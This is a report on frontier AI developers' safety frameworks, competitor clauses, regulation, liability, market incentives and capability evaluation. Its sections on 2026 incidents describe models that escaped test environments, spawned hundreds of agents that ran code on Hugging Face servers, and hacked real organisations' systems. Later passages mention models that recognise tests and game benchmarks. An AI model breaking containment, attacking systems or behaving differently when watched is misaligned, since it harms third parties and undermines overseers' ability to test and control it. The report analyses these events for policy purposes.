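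OpenAI was still using this framework in September 2026, when *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level, in cybersecurity. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. It announced a rewrite only two weeks before the designation, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

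Google DeepMind has partly withdrawn a condition that tied its safety commitments to those of competitors. Its first framework, in May 2024, did not mention competitors' safeguards. Under the second, in February 2025, Google's adoption of the framework's protocols could depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Google removed that condition in September 2025 but kept a narrower version for security, meaning the protection of model weights from theft. Google may adjust the recommended security level if a model is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security.

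Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) appears to keep some of this reasoning. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, the framework says that security measures deliver their full benefit only if the industry adopts them broadly. Even so, Frontier Risk's commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* found that the update raised one of the security standards, and criticised the framework's reliance on internal judgement.

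Meta's framework of February 2025 defines its "critical" threshold relative to other models. A model reaches the threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. If two companies release equally dangerous models, each can say that the catastrophe could have happened with the other's model, so neither model is critical under this definition. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

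Microsoft and Amazon, also in February 2025, used vaguer wording. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to available tools, including models whose weights anyone can download. Amazon asks whether a model gives material help beyond other public research and existing tools, such as internet search. Other companies' models might count as existing tools too.

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The competitor clause was an exception to that promise. Version 3.0 (February 2026) replaced the promise with two lists. The first covers what Anthropic plans to do whatever other companies do, such as maintaining its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. The second contains more demanding recommendations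 for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, commits Anthropic to delaying development and deployment, if necessary, in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, those past Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk before going ahead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction.

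Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless company, because Anthropic would then have no clear lead and its competitors would not all be careful. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but it has not promised to.

The rewrite also changed what happens when Anthropic knows little about its competitors. Version 2.2 required it to keep its safeguards unless it concluded that a rival was lax, while version 3.4 requires it to delay only if it has good evidence about its competitors. That evidence may be hard to get, particularly from all of them. If there are five relevant competitors and each has an independent 80% chance of providing convincing evidence, the chance that all five do so is only about a third.

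A separate commitment can only raise standards. If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

Anthropic presents the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. If careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research and benefit the public. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. So it had given up a firm commitment because of what it expected other developers to do, which is the clearest case so far of such an expectation changing a published safety standard.

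Government policy also mattered. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* quoted Anthropic's complaint that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, while safety had gained little traction at the federal level. The old clause had relied on Anthropic persuading the US government to step in, which looked less likely by 2026.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), objected that the company had broken promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. He considers the new policy a plan that Anthropic can change whenever it likes, and concludes that outsiders have to trust the company. In an exchange he recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the policy's rewrite among his criticisms of Anthropic. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, answered with a list of sacrifices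 the company had made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model. Those sacrifices are evidence that a company can act carefully without a binding commitment, but rivals can't tell from them what it will do next time.

The new policy does make competitor-based reasoning easier to see. If Anthropic judges that the overall risk from the industry is high but goes ahead partly because its own marginal risk is low, its regular Risk Report must explain the comparison with competitors and what Anthropic has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, approval is required from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the reports assess overall as well as marginal risk, so Anthropic can use them to signal that the industry as a whole has become too dangerous.

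The commitments about highly capable models may soon matter. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for automating AI research by July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The clear-lead commitment also covers models that Anthropic will "imminently develop", so it could apply already if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic says it is still evaluating the implications.

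### The case for the clauses

Safeguards cost money and delay products. If one company has already made a dangerous model available to anyone, a second company may spend heavily on safeguards that prevent almost no harm, and the money might do more good elsewhere. The second company may also lose customers to the first, leaving fewer people using the safer model.

Any company under enough pressure can rewrite a voluntary policy. A written clause that states when the company would loosen its safeguards and what it would disclose at least lets outsiders check whether it followed its own procedure.

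OpenAI's condition that it must remain more protective than the other developer limits how far it can lower its safeguards. If every company obeyed this rule and judged its rivals accurately, none could use it to become the laxest, so a race to the bottom could start only with a company that ignored the rule or misjudged its rivals. The other companies could then lower their safeguards most of the way to that company's level without breaking the rule.

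Competitive pressure doesn't always favour weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and staff, and can help a company influence future regulation. Loosening safeguards in response to a rival may also increase a company's legal liability.

### Three judgements about a rival

Before loosening its safeguards on these grounds, a company has to judge how capable the rival's model is, how good the rival's safeguards are, and how its own change would affect total risk. Williams and colleagues found that companies don't explain in their frameworks how they will make these judgements.

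Developers find it hard to judge the capabilities of even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in May 2025, it had full access to the model but was still working out whether the model had passed the relevant threshold. A company judging a rival's model may have to rely on press releases and published test results, which may exaggerate the model's abilities or come from tests that aren't comparable.

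A company that is unsure about its own model protects the public by assuming the worst, because it then adds safeguards. But assuming the worst when it is unsure about a rival's model can give the company a reason to remove its safeguards, which can endanger the public.

A rival's safeguards are also hard to assess. Companies keep some of them secret so that attackers can't study them, and a model's answers don't reveal everything its developer did before release. Two companies may achieve the same protection by different methods. Williams and colleagues write that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring how well even their own safeguards work.

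Mistakes about competitors' safeguards can start a decline in safety even if nobody has behaved badly. Suppose two companies both try to follow OpenAI's rule about staying more protective than competitors. Both have safeguards worth 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, but each underestimates the other's by 10 points. The first thinks its rival is at 70 and moves to 71, believing that it is still the more protective of the two. The rival sees 71 as 61 and moves to 62. The first company then sees 62 as 52 and moves to 53.

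OpenAI's requirements to confirm the facts rigorously and share information might stop this process early, because the rival could correct the mistake. But companies have an incentive to think well of their own safeguards and badly of other companies'.

The number of competitors matters because a company needs only one lax rival to justify changing its safety commitments. If it compares itself with five equally careful companies and has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging each one lax, it has a 41% chance of making that mistake at least once.

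An evaluator that had tested both companies' models could compare them much more reliably than either company could. OpenAI and Anthropic took a step toward such comparisons in 2025, when they ran safety tests on each other's models. But confidentiality agreements may prevent an evaluator from telling one client how another's safeguards performed, so the company considering a change might never learn that it was wrong.

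Even a company with perfect information about its rival must decide how much of an increase in total risk is acceptable. OpenAI rules out a "meaningful" increase and Anthropic's old clause referred to a "small" one, but neither term gives an evaluator a number to check.

### Whether total risk stays the same

The companies' argument is strongest for the theft of model weights. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, a thief gains little by stealing another. The situation is also unlikely to improve, because the owner of the downloadable model can't take back the copies. According to Williams and colleagues, the European Union's Code of Practice appears to allow companies to compare their security with that of open models, but it is less clear whether companies may do the same for other safeguards.

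Deliberate misuse is more complicated. Suppose a terrorist group wants help with a biological weapon, and one company's model already provides it. A second company adds no risk by loosening its safeguards only if the group knows about the first company's model, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing from using both.

Williams and colleagues doubt the first two conditions and think the third is unlikely to hold. Potential attackers may know only the most famous models, or lack the computers and skills to run a downloadable one. If only 30 out of 100 potential attackers would find and use the rival's model, loosening the safeguards on a famous one could help some of the other 70. Two models with different strengths may also enable an attack that neither could support alone.

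A lax rival may also improve its safeguards. If it has kept its model on its own servers, it can do so within a week, while a company that lowered its standards to match may take longer to reverse that decision. None of the clauses that Williams and colleagues quote specifies what should happen then.

Accidents usually increase with the number of users. Suppose a lax company's chatbot gives seriously harmful medical advice to five users per million, and a careful company's chatbot does so to one per million. If the lax company has 10 million users and the careful company has 100 million, they harm 150 people in total. If the larger company becomes equally lax, the total rises to 550. The larger company's safeguards therefore protect 400 people, even though its competitor is lax.

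The argument is weaker still for loss of control, in which people can no longer direct a model or shut it down. One company's poor safeguards don't stop another company's model from escaping. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of causing such an event, the chance that at least one does is 1.99%. Williams and colleagues think the combined risk could be even higher, because escaped models might amplify each other's harmful behaviour or exchange code.

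A second dangerous model adds less risk if the first is already extremely dangerous. If a rival's model has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, another with a 1% chance raises the total only to 50.5%. But a company facing a rival that dangerous would do far more good by getting someone to stop the rival than by saving money on its own safeguards.

### Sudden collapse and slow drift

Safety standards could fall suddenly if one company weakened its safeguards and the others followed. In Morris and Shin's model, the most visible company can become the industry's reference point. Under these clauses, the reference point would be the least careful company whose model was capable enough to count. Suppose six developers each have safeguards rated 80, and one drops to 40. If the other five use a clause like OpenAI's, they can drop to 41, just above the first company's level, without breaking their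 own policies.

A collapse like that would at least be noticeable, because under a condition like OpenAI's, each company would have to announce its change. Five such announcements would probably draw attention from reporters and politicians, and a government might then be able to restore the old standard.

Slow drift is harder to stop, because each company can reasonably say that its own contribution is small. If ten companies in turn each increase total risk by 5%, the increases compound to about 63%, but the announcement of each one would not attract much attention. Williams and colleagues cite a warning from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, that companies' use of marginal risk could lead to "risk creep". The Forum suggested that companies might benefit from harmonising their practices.

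A fixed baseline would expose the drift much sooner. Suppose the companies agree that total risk must never rise more than 10% above its level in a particular year. The first 5% increase is within the limit, but the second would exceed it by bringing the total to 10.25% above the baseline. If each company compares itself only with the one before, all ten increases pass. The fixed limit works only if somebody tracks the total, which no single developer is well placed to do.

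Williams and colleagues show that the policies permit both kinds of decline, but policy documents can't show how often companies loosen their safeguards because of a rival. There is some evidence from 2026 of a company tightening its safeguards instead. OpenAI paused some of its training and put its largest training run on hold after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. It also required new monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing needed for its most capable training runs.

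OpenAI made those changes after a failure of its own, so they are weak evidence of how it would respond to a careless rival. It does seem to worry about being the only careful developer. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reported around the start of December that OpenAI wanted leading developers to prove they had adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, so that cautious companies would not be at a commercial disadvantage.

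## What regulators, courts, customers and the public accept

Besides predicting how competitors will react, a developer has to guess what regulators will investigate, what courts will call negligent, what customers will pay for and how much risk the public will accept. These groups rarely see a safety test and mostly hear about testing when something goes wrong. In the summer of 2026, some of the tests themselves did harm.

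### Tests that escaped

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), two models had generated more than 700 agents (programs that pursue a task on their own), which worked together in the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a later OpenAI technical report showing that the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers.

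Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own records for anything similar. It went through 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest to April. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

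These incidents happened during third-party evaluation, while the models were working in or through a test environment belonging to the evaluator, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The models also ran without the usual filters and monitoring, because the aim was to measure what they could do unrestrained. The tests from which an evaluator learns most about a dangerous model therefore also do the most damage if containment fails.

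### The European Commission

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand documents, get access to models, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

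The European Commission is legally entitled to far more access than most evaluators get. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can ask for a model's weights and source code, and for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the Commission's testers did, which makes it harder for the developer to prepare for the next test.

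The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. When it judges their independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but cannot choose one. These rules could be awkward to apply, because few people do this work and many have recently worked with a developer.

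A developer with a launch date probably has more to fear from a delay than from a fine. The Commission must give a company at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings before fining it. In an urgent case, it can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin, if it has initial evidence of a breach and there is a risk of serious damage. If the company with a €20 billion turnover sees a 5% chance of the maximum fine, the expected cost is €30 million. If a fifth of its sales are in Europe, losing them for a month would cost about €330 million.

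The European Commission has been cautious so far. Its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal technical discussions with developers as the "first tool of choice", with formal powers in reserve. A developer can therefore expect questions long before a penalty, as happened after the summer's incidents.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that by 9 October the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the questions covered how the largest companies used outside experts to test their models. She called such testing an obligation under the AI Act. That sounds firmer than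 the Code of Practice, which makes an exception for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second set of questions, asking how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen told ECO and other reporters that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

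Any such case may depend on whether the AI Act covers a model that is still being tested. Some lawyers think it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the rules would not apply during testing but would apply if a model got out and affected the European market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could instead be treated as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

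On the official's reading, a developer gets into trouble only if a test escapes. It can reduce that risk by containing its tests better, which is what the Commission wants, or by running fewer dangerous tests, which would leave everyone knowing less about the model. It could also avoid searching its old records. Nobody had noticed Anthropic's three incidents until Anthropic searched for them, and a company that expected to be punished for what it found would have had a reason not to search. Developers must report serious incidents, but they can't report what they don't know about. If the Commission treats Anthropic no better than a company that never looked, other developers will see less reason to search their own records.

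### Courts and common practice

Courts become involved only after someone has been hurt, but a developer can try to predict how they will rule. Under American negligence law, a company may have to pay for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Lawfare pointed out in 2024 that this already exposes frontier developers to considerable liability if their systems injure people or damage property. If reasonable care meant only doing what other companies do, developers could protect themselves by all being equally careless.

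An American court rejected that idea in 1932 in *The T. J. Hooper*, a case about coal barges. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were each towing three barges from Virginia to New York. In a gale off New Jersey, each tug lost a barge and its cargo. Radio weather reports would have warned the tugs in time to shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater, but neither had a working receiver. The trial judge ruled that the tugs were unseaworthy for this reason (Hand, 1932). The barges were also unseaworthy, because they leaked and their pumps failed.

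The tugs' owner could point out that only one towing line equipped its tugs with radios. The others relied on their crews' private sets, and those on these two tugs were out of order. Judge Learned Hand addressed this in a passage that the economist Jim Whitney reproduces. Hand noted that a suitable radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and protected the barges a great deal. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable practice, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. He added that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Judges still quote that line from Hand's court, the Second Circuit.

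In court, a single careful company can make it harder for all the careless ones to defend themselves, because it shows that a precaution was available and affordable. If one developer routinely checks that its test environments are sealed, a rival whose models escape will struggle to argue that nobody could have been expected to check. This differs from the beauty-contest model, in which a visible company with low standards can lower the standards of the others.

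Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed reported American cases and found that complying with a formal standard was almost never enough for a defendant to win, and that breaking one was rarely enough to lose. Courts asked whether the standard dealt with the risk in question, whether it reflected what people knew at the time, and whether a reliable expert had explained it. Hurwitz and Lu call their pool of cases relatively small, and few of the cases involved AI.

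Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to be especially wary of AI standards, because industry and governments are writing them before anyone has much experience of AI accidents. A developer that passes an agreed set of tests could use the result as evidence of care, but that might not be enough. Some legislative proposals would instead shield certified developers from liability.

Corporate Compliance Insights warns that plaintiffs may cite a company's internal AI policies and public statements as evidence of the care it owed. It advises companies to adopt realistic policies and follow them. Following this advice could make AI developers' safety frameworks more honest. But cautious lawyers might also advise developers to replace firm promises with vague ones, which would give outside evaluators less to check.

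Test results create a similar problem. If a developer finds a dangerous flaw and releases the model anyway, the result helps a plaintiff prove that the developer knew about it. The developer therefore has a reason to fix the flaw, but also a reason not to test for it. Under *The T. J. Hooper*, ignorance is a poor defence if the test is cheap and useful, particularly if a competitor already runs it.

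The threat of a lawsuit still deters developers too little, because they can expect to pay for only part of the harm they cause. Suppose that skipping some tests saves a developer $40 million and creates a 5% chance of an accident costing $1 billion. The expected harm is $50 million, so the tests are worth doing. But if victims could prove their case only half the time, the developer would expect to pay $25 million and would save money by skipping the tests. Damages from a catastrophe could also exceed everything the company owns, and it would never pay the rest. Mandatory insurance is one way to make developers face more of that cost in advance.

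### What customers will pay for

Customers can stop using an unsafe model without proving anything in court. Many of them are companies that build a developer's model into their own products, and they may lose business if the model misbehaves. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) works out how much safety this pressure would produce.

In the model, one provider sells access to an AI model to several firms that compete with one another. An example is a group of travel agencies that use a chatbot, which might give a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. It then negotiates a fee with each firm, and each firm decides how much further safety training to add. Last, the firms compete for consumers. Only the firms pay directly for accidents, through fines or a damaged reputation. The cost to a firm of serving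 one unit of demand is

a + b / N^β,

where N is the total amount of useful safety training from both sources. The cost that no amount of training can remove is a, while b is the part that training can reduce and β measures how quickly it does so.

A firm with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. That business is a gain for the firm but not for the industry as a whole, because another firm has lost it. Competing firms therefore invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

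But adding competitors doesn't necessarily make the product safer. With more of them, each firm sells less and has less to gain from cutting its costs. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to firms with moderately similar products (a similarity of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and β = 1, assuming the provider contributes little. The amount of safety training behind each product is set to 100 for two firms.

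| Competing firms | Safety training that the market produces | Training that would maximise industry profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 |

With ten firms, the market produces twice as much safety training as the industry would choose if it acted together, but a third less than with two firms, and avoidable accidents per use are 50% more common than with two. With enough firms, this trend can reverse, because the provider can spread the cost of its own safety training over all of them and may end up doing all the training itself.

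Tsoy finds that the provider, here the frontier developer, may invest too little in safety training. The training benefits every firm, but the provider bargains over fees and collects only part of that benefit. The firms might all be better off paying it to do more, but each negotiates separately. More training by the provider doesn't always make the final product safer. While the firms are still adding their own training, they cut back as the provider does more, and the total stays the same.

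Tsoy also finds that an audit enforcing a minimum level of safety never lowers total investment, though the provider may leave the market if the minimum is too strict. The calculation assumes perfect enforcement, so the auditor is always right and nobody can shop around for a lenient auditor. Moving some of the existing liability from the firms to the provider would change only the fees, because the provider would pass the cost on.

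All this depends on accidents costing the firms money. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and deals with more ordinary failures, such as toxic language and unqualified advice. Firms have less reason to invest in safety when the harm falls on people who aren't their customers, as it probably would in a biological attack. Their investment rises with the square root of b when β = 1, so if they bear only a quarter of the avoidable cost and people outside the market bear the rest, they do half as much safety training as they would if they bore all of it. They have no reason to do any if they bear none of the cost.

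Customers also have to be able to recognise a safe model. A travel agency can see how often its chatbot makes embarrassing mistakes, but it can't easily tell whether the model would help someone attack a power station. It might consult published ratings of the developer, but eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned buyers that these do not certify how safely a particular model will behave in use. The market therefore gives developers good reason to test for failures that annoy customers, but much less reason to test for the dangers that frontier safety evaluation mainly covers.

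### Who decides how much risk the public bears

Many of the people who would suffer from a catastrophe have no contract with an AI company and no say in its decisions. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, an April 2025 paper for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, Khlaaf and Myers West argue that this is the central failing of AI safety evaluation. They say society must decide how much risk it will accept before anyone can say whether a system is safe enough. Society has not made that decision for AI, so developers and organisations concerned with AI safety have made it themselves.

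Their main example of a better way is nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped to create modern risk analysis. He thought that in a democracy technical experts should only measure the risk, and society should decide whether to accept it. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people, which he considered similar to the risks of ordinary life, and a design target of about one death per 100 million people.

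By that reasoning, an evaluator should report how dangerous a model is and let elected governments and regulators, not the developer, decide whether the danger is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West think talk of an arms race with China makes matters worse because it lets companies present lower safety standards as a patriotic necessity. They are mainly concerned with military uses and critical infrastructure, where they foresee a race to the bottom.

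The nuclear limits would be hard to copy directly, since engineers can estimate how often a pump or valve will fail but not a model's absolute risk. Khlaaf and Myers West also dismiss existential risks from AI as speculative, which many evaluators would dispute. Their argument about who should decide doesn't depend on dismissing those risks, and would apply even more strongly if the risks were real.

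The choice of risk measure matters as much as the numerical limit. Starr distinguished the risk to an individual from the risk to society of an event that kills many people at once. If an AI system had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 100 million people, the average risk across the world's 8 billion people would be about one expected death per 80,000 people a year, well within Starr's upper limit. Yet few governments would knowingly license such a system. A limit on individual risk alone would allow it, although its risk is more than 1,000 times Starr's design target. Choosing between these limits is a political decision that an evaluator's measurements can't settle.

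The public can respond to a danger by voting, complaining or no longer using a product, but only if it knows about the danger. Much of what it knows comes from developers, who take a risk by being candid. When dpa asked Virkkunen about warnings from within the industry that AI might wipe out humanity, she replied that such talk could be part of the marketing, but that companies shouldn't put a system on the market if they call it very dangerous. A developer that expects this reaction may describe its test results more mildly, or avoid the tests most likely to produce alarming results. Virkkunen also saw a clear danger that competitive pressure would lead companies to release products without enough testing.

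### Whether exposure changes conduct

If developers care what these audiences think, publishing their failings should improve their behaviour. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has been grading developers since 2024. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a survey of the companies. The institute also published how the grades had changed since the previous edition, in December 2025.

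| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F |

Of the eight companies with an earlier grade, one improved and four got worse, so there is little sign here of developers competing for better marks. Bad publicity may still have some effect, since the companies might have done even worse without it. The experts also choose their own weights, so small changes in a grade may reflect the experts more than the company.

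The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. The Index urged Anthropic to reverse its decision, but the company has not restored its old promise.

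Over the same period, five companies published or expanded their safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU. The timing suggests that they responded more to the law than to their grades. But the law seems to have done more to get frameworks published than to make them strict. The reviewers complained that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits, or a clear statement of who could stop a release. More encouragingly, OpenAI came first for risk assessment partly because it had worked with a variety of outside testers.

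Criticism of a particular incident may work faster than a general grade. On 29 July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted OpenAI's brief account of the breach with Hugging Face's 23-page report. The same day, OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, would help assess how its models had behaved. In August, OpenAI published its full technical report, which included warning signs it had seen weeks before the breach. The criticism may have helped, but OpenAI was also under pressure from Hugging Face, which had its own evidence and could contradict an incomplete account.

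Anthropic was under no such pressure, because the organisations its models had attacked either didn't know or hadn't complained. It started looking because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident, and then urged other developers to do the same. Meta also reported that its models had hacked real systems during testing. Here one company's openness seems to have made the others more open, as in an assurance game.

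Anthropic also stood to gain from disclosing its incidents. It said they were less serious than OpenAI's because it had found them itself, its models had used an open connection rather than breaking out, and its newest model had stopped once it identified the target as real. A developer that admits a failure after a rival has done so can still look better than that rival, an advantage the first to disclose doesn't have.

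## How capability thresholds are set, tested and changed

To decide whether its own model has crossed a capability threshold, a developer describes a threat, picks something measurable to stand in for it, designs a test and sets a cut-off score. If it judges that the model has crossed the threshold, it adds safeguards. The developer has some freedom at every step, so two companies with identical frameworks could treat the same model very differently.

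### From a description to a number

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two biological and chemical thresholds. The lower one covers AI systems that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Nobody can test this directly, so a developer might measure how many novices complete a simulated laboratory step with the model's help, and then decide how much help is significant.

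Two companies may word a capability threshold identically in their frameworks but disagree about whether a model crosses it. Suppose 10% of novices succeed at a task with an internet search and 30% succeed with the model. The model is over the threshold if a company sets the line at twice the internet-search success rate, but not if it sets the line at five times that rate.

xAI published an actual cut-off. Its framework of August 2025 ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the records of a watchdog group, the Midas Project. xAI's explanation was that the cut-off didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control is arguably a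 greater danger with a model that acts by itself. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

Because xAI published a number, outsiders could see that the first release missed the threshold, which they couldn't have done with a word like "significant". But the number also gave xAI a target. On a test with 1,000 questions, luck alone can move a score by three points, so 49% and 51% are nearly the same result, even though only one passes. There is no evidence that xAI tuned the model to pass or repeated the test until it did, but a company could do either.

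Companies can also dispute which safeguards a crossed threshold requires. In February 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, its first model at that level. Its framework seemed to require safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the standard, but argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement covered only models that could also act autonomously over long periods. OpenAI had no robust way to test for that ability, so on its reading the requirement might never apply. Two outside critics whom Gallagher cites, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording clear.

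Google's dispute was about whether it needed to run new evaluations. In its framework, Google promises to do so when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A Google spokesperson told the Midas Project that the mode ran on the older model and that the older model's evaluations still applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run further evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along.

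### Effort, time and tests that have become too easy

Getting a model to perform at its best, which developers call elicitation, can greatly change a test result. If a model solves a hard task in 10% of attempts, a tester who allows one attempt will record a 10% success rate, while one who allows ten independent attempts and counts the best will record about 65%, which may cross the threshold.

In October 2024, Anthropic admitted in its public log of policy changes that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step (Anthropic, 2026). It thought the risk of badly underestimating its models' capabilities was low, and began tracking such gaps.

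Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late, and in one area its tests were not designed to provide the safety margin in its original policy. That policy required new tests whenever a model's effective compute (the computing power used to train it, adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold. It also required a sixfold margin before the threshold, so that a model would not cross it unnoticed between tests.

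Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between tests from three months to six because rushed tests had been worse. It dropped the sixfold margin because nobody could yet measure such a margin with confidence. Both reasons are plausible, but in both cases Anthropic relaxed a rule after falling short of it.

Outside testers often can't extend their testing time. In July 2026, some of them said they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They often had to share one connection to the model and quickly reached its usage limit. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000, a tester with time for 5,000 runs will almost certainly see it, but one with time for 500 will miss it about 60% of the time.

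Many tests have also become too easy. Axios reported that frontier models were scoring so highly on routine cybersecurity tests that their real abilities were difficult to measure. If every model scores 95%, the test can't distinguish a slightly dangerous model from an extremely dangerous one. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, called the situation "a crisis in benchmarking" and suspected that some companies might be training their models on the tests.

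Harder tests are expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluator EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Buying 50 would cost $2.5 million to $5 million, at least four times Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a whole audit at their lowest level.

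When tests stop being informative, a developer has to rely more on judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating entry-level AI research. It admitted that crossing the threshold was becoming hard to rule out, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, which was close to what its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

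Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues that testing just before release is too late, because a capable misaligned model could do harm during training or internal testing.

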